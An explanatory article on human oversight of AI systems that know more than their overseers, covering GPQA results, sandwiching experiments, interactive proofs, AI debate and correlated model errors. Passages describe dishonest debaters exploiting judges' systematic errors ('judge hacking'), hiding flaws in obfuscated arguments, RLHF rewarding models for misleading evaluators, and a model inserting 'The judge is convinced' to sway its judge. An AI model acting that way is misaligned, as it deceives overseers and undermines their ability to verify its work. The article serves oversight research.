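# Human oversight of AI systems that know more than their overseers

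## What it means to oversee a system that knows more

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Laws increasingly rely on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems. The overseer is the person or team responsible for accepting, rejecting or correcting the system's output. Oversight is manageable when the overseer knows the subject at least as well as the system does. It becomes much harder when the knowledge gap, the difference between what the system and its overseer know in a domain, is large.

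GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of science questions that David Rein and colleagues released in late 2023, shows how wide that gap can be. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Experts who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). That figure rises to 74% if one excludes mistakes the experts later recognised. Skilled people from outside the field, who had free use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average, answered 34% correctly. Guessing would have given them 25%.

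GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, scored 39%. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, OpenAI reported 96.0% for its own model in *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch page, compared with 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 96.3% in an outside test, published in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

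The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* concedes that the comparison with people is "not perfectly clean". The human figures come from the full collection, while the recent model scores come from Diamond, a subset for which Rein and colleagues broadly kept the questions that expert checkers had got right and most non-experts had got wrong. Neither human figure therefore applies to Diamond, although Artificial Analysis prints both beside it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a closer comparison, in which the company recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, against 78% for OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. Some GPQA questions also contain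 mistakes, so the answer key itself is fallible. These reservations make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are not enough to account for the recent models' lead of about 26 points over OpenAI's recruits.

### Verifying, overseeing and contesting

Someone who oversees a system is responsible for what happens with its output, which involves more than checking whether the output is correct. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening to reduce risk. To intervene, people must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to act on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it gives people the responsibility without the power.

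People contest decisions made about them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats contestability as a layperson's ability to get a past unfavourable decision changed, with an expert's help if necessary. Contesting a decision means saying that it was wrong, which differs from what researchers call recourse. A loan applicant uses recourse when they learn that a higher income would have led to approval and reapply once they earn more. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that such an applicant accepts the original decision as correct. In practice, contesting a decision requires a way to file the challenge, an impartial reconsideration, an explanation and a remedy, the elements that *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets out.

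Any one of the three can succeed where the other two fail. Suppose that a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head, a setting that Gaube and colleagues also use, and that the tool misses a bleed. A researcher who rereads old scans a year later may spot the bleed and so verify that the output was wrong, but she has no authority over the tool, and the patient never hears of the error. In a second case, the hospital's clinical lead, who is not a radiologist, notices that the tool has flagged far fewer bleeds since the hospital changed its scanners, and suspends it. This oversight succeeds because it lowers the risk to later patients, though nobody has established whether any single report was right. In a third case, the radiologist signs the mistaken report, the hospital refuses follow-up care because of it, and the patient objects that her file leaves out a fall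 she had the day before. She cannot read a scan and the radiologist's check has already failed, yet the hospital reopens the case and grants the care because of the fall, without anyone settling what the scan shows.

An output can also be correct without answering the question. The tool may be right that there is no fresh bleeding when the doctor wanted to know about an old injury. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a "specification gap" of this kind, in which the overseer can see a person's instruction but not what the person had in mind.

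### False acceptance and false rejection

An overseer can fail by approving a wrong output, which is a false acceptance, or by turning down a right one, which is a false rejection. If the CT tool reports no bleed, a false acceptance leaves a bleed untreated, while a false rejection may lead to a procedure the patient did not need. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from the psychology of perception. The overseer gathers cues that something is wrong and steps in when they seem strong enough. Stepping in on weaker cues catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. To reduce both failures at once, the overseer needs better cues or more skill in reading them.

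The average accuracy of a human check hides both. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right, *a* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts, and *r* the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects. The share of correct verdicts is then

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

When *p* is close to 1, the value of *a* hardly affects the total. Suppose a system gets 96 of 100 answers right. An overseer who approves everything catches none of the four errors, but 96 of her verdicts are correct. A colleague who catches all four errors but also rejects four good answers has 96 correct verdicts too, so an employer who looks only at the average cannot tell them apart.

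Suppose an overseer relies on her own knowledge across a gap like the one in GPQA. She works out each answer herself, gets 34% right, and rejects any answer from the system that differs from her own. If her mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, she would reject about 63 of the 96 right answers and catch about three of the four wrong ones, so only about 36% of her verdicts would be correct. Approving everything would make 96% of her verdicts correct, but it would catch none of the four errors.

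Overreliance means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy warrants. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says that it leads people to miss wrong or unfair outputs. The paper also notes the irony that organisations adopt many AI systems to improve on human experts, then put those same experts in charge of overseeing them. Overreliance can also have causes other than a knowledge gap. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had failed to flag, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55% even when the information needed to catch the mistake was available, so more expertise alone would probably not have helped.

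### Ways to check without equal knowledge

An overseer who cannot judge an output directly still has several options:

- Have another person or a separate system redo the work independently, and compare the results.
- Sample a few parts at random and examine those closely.
- Test the consequences, for example by running the program or repeating the experiment.
- Ask related questions and check that the answers are consistent with one another.
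- Require a formal proof, in which software can check every step.
- Hear an opposing expert who has a reason to find fault.
- Rely on the system's track record with similar tasks.

The meaning of a pass depends on the check. A consistency check can expose an error even when nobody knows the true answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives the general method, which is to find inputs related in a way that a person can verify, then identify a relation that must hold between their true answers. For example, a forecasting model that gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2035 has made a mistake, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035. The paper applies such checks to problems that include chess positions and forecasts, and reports violations in every setting it tries. Passing proves much less than failing, since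 wrong answers can also be consistent with one another. A track record indicates how likely similar outputs are to be right, but not which ones will be wrong.

Several of these methods work because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 times 97 makes 8,051 takes one multiplication. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a collection of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but for which a program can evaluate a proposed solution. Machine-checked proofs offer a similar advantage for a much wider range of mathematics.

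This only works if the answer comes with something to inspect, and many answers do not. On GPQA, non-experts had the right option in front of them beside three wrong ones and still picked it only 34% of the time. Negative findings are also hard to check. When the CT tool marks a suspected bleed, a radiologist can look at the marked spot, but when it reports no bleed, she has to read the whole scan to check, which is the work the tool was supposed to take over. A reader who does not understand the science may be unable to see what is wrong or missing in a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, the examples in *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

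### Why training depends on the raters

The quality of human checking matters well before anyone uses a system, because developers train models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a human rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. In a common version, if answers A and B have the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

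1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores.

This procedure gets its information about correctness only from the raters. If they choose at random whenever they cannot tell which answer is right, the model learns little about correctness from those questions. A consistent bias, say towards the more confident answer or the one with more references, is worse, because the reward model reproduces it and training strengthens it. A false acceptance in ordinary use lets one bad output through, but a pattern of false acceptances in training teaches the model to produce more bad outputs. *Empirical Progress on Debate* calls it well documented that RLHF can give models an incentive to mislead their evaluators.

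Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, refers to methods meant to keep human supervision accurate as AI systems surpass their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) expect these methods to build on RLHF, and say that they must also work when models know things that people do not, or try to mislead them.

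### How to score oversight when nobody knows the truth

Anyone who proposes an oversight method has to show that it works, which requires checking overseers' verdicts against answers known to be correct. If the system knows more than everyone, nobody can supply those answers, and a method that left overseers confident but wrong could look just like one that worked.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this that she called sandwiching. Bowman and colleagues developed it into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts supervise the model using the method being tested, without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts only grade the result at the end.

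In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical textbook. They might start by accepting only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence, though Bowman and colleagues note that this could fail. Clinicians grade the results but can't help before then, because the non-experts stand in for all of humanity at a time when nobody better informed is available. If a clinician could correct them partway through, the result would partly measure the clinician's knowledge.

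Bowman and colleagues divide the work into an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it does the task properly. The experts then grade the result, and in the outer loop the researchers revise the method and try again. The goal is a method whose inner loop succeeds on the first attempt, because no one could grade a system that surpasses all experts.

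The score is the gap that remains between non-expert and expert supervision. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses this measure for people who want a piece of software but can neither fully specify it nor reliably check the result. On GPQA, for example, non-experts score 34% and experts 65%, so a method that raised non-experts to 60% would reduce the gap from 31 points to 5.

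Such a result would still be only indirect evidence that the method can take experts beyond their own level. It would show that the method can bring non-experts close to expert level, but the method could fail for experts if a more capable model is also better at exploiting its weaknesses. The design also needs experts who are better than the model, and these are becoming harder to find. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues could run a small first experiment on exam questions with a model that still made frequent mistakes. On GPQA, which Epoch AI now calls clearly saturated, non-experts could beat the experts' score by copying a current model's answers. One way to restore the gap between non-experts and experts is to withhold information, for instance by letting the AI system read a short story that the human judge has not seen. Anyone who has read the story then counts as an expert. But the judge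 could close this gap with half an hour's reading, which would not be enough to close the gap between a layperson and a physicist.

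## Formal theory: what a weaker checker can establish

A sandwiching experiment shows how well an oversight method works for the people and tasks in the experiment. Theoretical computer science can offer a stronger guarantee by proving that a checking procedure works against every possible adviser, including dishonest ones that know far more than the person checking. But each proof rests on assumptions that people may not meet.

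Most of this work builds on interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions before accepting or rejecting the claim. The procedure is complete if the verifier very probably accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and sound if the verifier very probably rejects a false claim, whatever the prover does.

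### Checking a product without multiplying

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes about *n*³ multiplications by the usual method, because the product has *n*² entries and each one needs *n* multiplications. Suppose an AI system supplies a matrix *C* and claims that it is the product *AB*. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a way to check this in about *n*² steps:

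1. Write down a column *t* of *n* zeros and ones, tossing a coin for each.
2. Multiply *B* by *t*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *t* and compare the two columns. If they differ, reject *C*.

The two columns always agree if *C* is right and differ at least half the time if it is wrong. If the entry in row *j* and column *k* of *C* is wrong, switching the *k*-th coin toss from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed changes the difference between the columns in row *j* by the size of the error. That difference cannot be zero both before and after the switch, so the columns differ for at least one of the two values of the toss.

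For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the system reports 9 instead of 8. If both coins give 1, the verifier gets (8, 18) from *A* and *B* but (8, 19) from *C*, and rejects. If the second coin gives 0, the verifier multiplies the wrong entry by 0, and *C* passes.

Each check uses fresh coin tosses, so a wrong matrix passes ten checks with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ten checks take about 30 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full product. The verifier doesn't have to compute the correct product or know how the system arrived at *C*. The system must hand over *C* before the coin tosses, because if it knew *t* it could choose errors that cancel out.

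### A person as the verifier

Classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that never makes mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace it with a person who sometimes does. Suppose she carries out each check of a true claim correctly with probability 0.98, and that any mistake makes the check fail. She completes ten checks without a mistake with probability 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%, so she rejects a correct matrix almost one time in five.

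Checking errors affect false acceptance much less. If 5% of failed checks go unnoticed, a wrong matrix passes a single check with probability at most 0.525 instead of 0.5, and passes ten with probability about 0.0016, or 1 in 630. Doubling the number of checks to 20 would make false acceptance negligible, but she would then accept only 67% of correct matrices.

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about such a verifier. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person executes a check correctly. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The person starts with a score of 1 and divides it by this bound after every pass. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of false acceptance she is willing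 to take.

The first theorem states that she will accept a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the AI system adapts its answers to everything she has asked. If the claim is false, the score does not rise on average from one round to the next, so the reasoning is similar to that for a gambler in a fair game, who starts with 1 coin and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20. With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.95, reaching a δ of 1 in 1,000 takes 11 passed checks, compared with 10 for a flawless verifier.

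The second theorem covers true claims. If *h* is the lowest probability with which an honest system answers a question adequately, and *k* is the number of passes the person needs, she accepts a true claim with probability at least (*hc*)<sup>*k*</sup>, provided she has time for *k* rounds.

Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent, but the value of *c* must hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones, and not just on average. Suppose that 5% of failed checks go unnoticed because one reviewer in twenty approves everything, while the other nineteen notice every failed check. If the same reviewer does all ten checks, a false claim has about a 5% chance of acceptance, roughly thirty times the figure of 0.0016.

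Splitting a review into small checks has a cost, because a true claim must survive all of them and the person has less effort to spend on each. With a limit of δ on false acceptance and γ on false rejection, *k* equally reliable checks are certain to meet both limits if

(1 − *c*(1 − *q*))<sup>*k*</sup> ≤ δ and (*hc*)<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1 − γ.

One large check has to satisfy the same conditions with *k* = 1 and its own values of *c*, *q* and *h*. Small checks have the advantage when they meet both limits and the large one misses at least one. Zhang and colleagues work through an example with 20-by-20 matrices, a 5% limit on false acceptance and a 10% limit on false rejection. They assume that a person who multiplies the matrices in full gets it right about 93.8% of the time, so they could accept a wrong matrix in up to 6.2% of cases, which is above the 5% limit. Five of Freivalds' checks reduce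 this to 3.3% and reject at most 8.9% of correct matrices. Four checks would accept too many wrong matrices, and six would reject too many correct ones.

Each small check has to be about 98.9% reliable in this example, whereas the large one would need only 95%. Splitting the work therefore helps only if each piece becomes much easier. The result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. When Zhang and colleagues halve their assumed mental load for the full multiplication, that task also meets both limits.

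Their other example shows how much the number of checks needed depends on the structure of the task. An AI system proposes a conference schedule, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements from a list of 100, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If the schedule has one conflict, a random check has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. With *c* = 0.9 and δ = 0.05 she would need 332 passes in a row, so she would be better off going through the whole list once. If she used four checks out of five on whatever looked suspicious in the conversation, she would need 1,663, because only the random checks carry a guarantee. Freivalds' check needs far fewer passes because one wrong entry in *C* affects the result for at least half of all possible coin tosses.

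### Two advisers instead of one

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the verifier a second adviser. Two AI systems compete by taking turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal draws on complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The judge in this theory works in polynomial time, meaning that her working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

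Such a judge can decide the problems in the class NP, those for which a "yes" has a proof that she can check quickly, with a single adviser who presents an answer and evidence for it. If she has two advisers who play perfectly, she can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games of limited length. It contains NP and is widely believed to be far larger. The proof relies on writing any PSPACE problem in the form "there is a statement *x* such that for every reply *y* there is an answer *z*…", ending in a condition that the judge can check. Alice picks *x* and *z*, Bob picks *y*, and the adviser defending the correct answer has a winning move at every turn.

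Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, with four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. There are actually six, and Bob says that the second count is wrong. Alice has to split that count and claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the second half again. Two rounds later Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that it is 3 times 5. Each round halves the range, so a billion numbers would take 30 rounds, but the judge would still check only one number and some additions.

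The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never errs. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy. For debates in ordinary language, they rely on the further claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, add that the debaters must have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them must be truthful.

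A 1992 theorem shows that a single prover, without a second adviser, can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE, provided that the verifier can ask random questions over many rounds. But the theorem requires a full mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgment. We can ask a person a question and get an answer, but we cannot write down the rule that produced it. Unlike the 1992 theorem, the debate result still holds when the computation includes questions to such a "black box".

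Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough even then if the conclusion is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the human answers would not overturn it. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. In one version of their method, a conclusion that survives errors in up to 1% of the answers requires on the order of 100 human judgments, however many the full computation contains. They argue that conclusions based on human judgment ought to be robust anyway, since people make mistakes. When a conclusion depends on every answer, as in the schedule with one conflict, an earlier impossibility result they cite rules out a general shortcut for a single prover.

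### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater can refute a false argument only if he can find the flaw in it. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051, which is 83 times 97, is prime. She divides the smaller numbers from 2 upwards into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks the range with 83 in it, narrows it down over the next few rounds and wins. He cannot do this with a number hundreds of digits long that someone made by multiplying two secret primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and RSA encryption depends on how hard those are to find. Bob therefore knows that Alice's argument has a flaw, but he can only guess which range it is in, and if he guesses right he has to guess again in the next round.

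This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it also arose on its own in earlier practical work on debate. The judge in the example could run the fast test herself, but she has no such test for a long argument about a drug's safety, and she can't tell an argument with a well-hidden flaw from a sound one.

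*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the computing power of the debaters as well as the judge, and requires the debaters to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win. For a large software change, however, the AI system would have to document how and why every part of the code works, even though the judge looks at very little of it.

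Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem by giving the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim up in turn. In the last round, a human judges what is left. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's probability was, but only if she got the direction right.

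Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, neither side can tell which, and Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he will be off by about one, so she gains almost nothing from hiding it. If Alice is honest and Bob lies about his probabilities, she can pursue the discrepancy through later rounds until he contradicts either himself or the human judge. Later rounds carry higher rewards, so her gain there makes up for anything she lost earlier.

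The main theorem shows that an honest prover whose argument meets a condition called stability can expect a reward above a known minimum, whatever the estimator does. It also shows that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep her average reward low while using not much more computing power than she does. The bound on the estimator's computing power stays close to the prover's only if she makes few subclaims at a time, because each additional subclaim multiplies that bound by at least eight.

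An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies have found effective. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, and ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps is far less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two are wrong together, the proof is certain to contain an error, so ρ is 100.

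The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones, to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, and debating only the rest. Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it gives debaters in training a reason to be correct but doesn't assure the judge that any particular verdict is right. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and have since joined as authors.

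### How little the judge has to read

Human time is scarce, so it matters how much of a debate the judge needs to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this by "debate query complexity", the smallest number of bits of the question and the transcript that she must read to reach the right verdict. Its main tool is cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob gives the number of one step that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step.

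If the computation has *s* elementary steps, the judge reads at most log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits. Almost all of them encode the number Bob gave, and the other three are the two inputs and the output of the disputed step. The judge reads about 23 bits for a computation of a million steps and about 43 for one of a trillion. The main theorem extends this to everything that debate can decide efficiently, and shows that the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The judge cannot read many fewer bits, because any answer that depends on all of a million bits requires her to read about 20.

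Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as strong theoretical support for debate as a practical method. But they again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open how many queries are needed when the debaters are limited or the judge has to consult human values. A judge who reads only a few bits may also still have a lot of work to do. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their disagreement to whether one lemma follows from a theorem and a definition. A judge unfamiliar with the concepts can't tell whether it does, so the debaters have to continue until they reach an inference she can check.

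### When judges make the same mistakes

Cross-examination also makes the verdict depend on a single judgment, so if the judge gets it wrong, the rest of the debate cannot correct her. Irving and colleagues were already concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy.

A vote helps if the judges err independently. When each of nine judges is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if a question misleads most people, so that each judge has a 40% chance of getting it right, a majority of the nine is right only 27% of the time, and adding judges lowers that further. Even a milder overlap in errors limits how much a larger panel helps. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026) implies that if the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, the variance of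 a panel's error never falls below half that of a single judge, however large the panel.

A dishonest debater can exploit judges' errors by choosing where the debate goes. If people misjudge 5% of the simple questions in which a debate might end, an honest exchange will rarely reach one of them, but a debater who knows which they are can steer towards them. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues called this "judge hacking" in 2026. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise Voudouris and colleagues' argument that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of diverse people may reduce the risk but a bias that the jurors share survives in a larger jury. The reliability of debate therefore depends on the judges' accuracy on the worst questions that a debater can reach, which may be much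 lower than their average accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that such errors exist. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided more than 60% of the time with the debater whose case contained a bias. AI systems can also learn to tailor their output to sway a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a model that, when trained without an opponent to persuade another model, began inserting remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

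### Error rates and questions without checkable parts

All these guarantees need a figure for how often people get the checks wrong, which mathematics cannot provide. In Freivalds' check, algebra shows that *q* is 1/2, but *c* depends on the people doing the check. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people can reliably carry out the checks the paper proposes. Counting volunteers' mistakes would not be enough, because *c* has to hold for every person and every round, even when an AI system presents accurate answers in a way that makes mistakes more likely. An experiment can show that *c* is too low, but testing a few such presentations cannot rule out a worse one.

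The theorems also apply only to claims that are definitely true or false, and only to those claims exactly as written. A schedule can meet all 100 requirements on the organiser's list and still be useless because she forgot to list the lunch break. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgments.

Many important questions fall between these and matrix products. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers. Someone can break this question into smaller ones, but some of those will also call for judgment, and experts will disagree about them. Existing methods assume that a single person can answer every part clearly and correctly. Breaking the question up can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how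 often that is true of such research is unknown.

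## Philosophy and economics: trusting experts one cannot check

When an overseer cannot break a question into parts that she can check, she has to judge the source of the answer instead. People have long done this with doctors, mechanics and lawyers. Philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to trust experts in this way, and economists have studied what keeps experts honest when customers cannot tell good work from bad.

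### Epistemic dependence

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, she has good reasons to believe the claim, even if she could never follow the expert's reasoning. Researchers depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

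He concludes that a layperson may raise objections but should accept the expert's verdict even if her objection still seems good to her, because only the expert can judge whether it is any good. She may refuse if she has grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues. If the experts disagree and she cannot rank them, she should suspend belief where she can.

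Hardwig also holds that the layperson has no evidence for the claim itself, only evidence that the expert knows what he is talking about. Almassi (2007) rejects this part of Hardwig's view in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, arguing that if an expert's word were never evidence, most of the 99 physicists would lack evidence for their own result. Hardwig had anticipated this objection and replied that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's, whether or not we call them evidence.

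A bigger difficulty for oversight is that an overseer who followed Hardwig's advice to defer would approve everything the system produced and catch none of its mistakes.

### The novice and two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argues that a layperson's trust in experts need not be blind. He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of her own to test them against. Debate between AI systems is designed to create this situation. The novice might use five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

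A novice cannot assess most of the premises in the arguments, but she can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick, smooth answers, because well-coached witnesses can give them too. Both signs are weak with AI systems. A language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, so it rarely reveals ignorance by failing to answer, as a human expert might. Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it. RLHF creates a similar problem if raters prefer a convincing manner.

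Third-party appraisals of human experts include degrees and professional licences, while those of AI systems include benchmark scores and outside audits. A medical degree suggests many abilities that the exams didn't test, because people who pass them usually have those abilities, but a model with the same marks may not. If another model does the appraising, its own mistakes affect the result. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake. Judges also underrate more accurate models, because they reject right answers to questions they get wrong. A judge that knows less than the system it appraises is therefore a poor measure of how much more the system knows.

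A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites an analysis of cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Users of an AI system can usually find out who sells it, but they rarely know what its training rewarded. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder to notice, and developers could create one by training their models in similar ways.

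Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, a novice could not predict whether an eclipse would occur over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. This method suits AI systems well because a tester can put thousands of old questions to the same model in an afternoon. However, the answers may have been in the model's training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts by three models, reports a pattern consistent with this problem on some questions. Showing that errors are rare also requires a long record. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 representative cases without an error, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

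### What agreement among models adds

Counting experts is tempting, but Goldman shows that it can mislead. Suppose the novice knows that expert X believes a claim H. The agreement of another expert, Y, gives her further evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false).

If Y repeats whatever X says, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. A guru and a thousand such followers therefore count as one opinion. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle does not always hold because, for example, people who choose their guru carefully may give an outsider some reason to trust him. Models that learned from the same text did not choose their source in this way.

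Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose two models judge 1,000 claims, half of them true, and each misjudges 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Each model accepts 450 true claims and 50 false ones, so 90% of the claims it accepts are true. If the models err independently, both accept 405 true claims and 5 false ones, so 98.8% of the claims they both accept are true. If they make the same errors, that figure stays at 90%.

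Now suppose that their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both models accept as

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)),

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The result is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%, so both models accept 23 false claims instead of 5. With the same correlation on true claims, they both accept 423 of those, and about 95% of what they agree on is true. The second model has removed about half of the false acceptances rather than nine tenths.

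Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A panel of *k* judges with an average correlation of φ is equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes, or 2.2 for these nine. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges. Human annotators' errors overlapped less, but the answer key was the majority view of human annotators, which favours the humans in this comparison.

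A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer from 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would not have known which one to believe.

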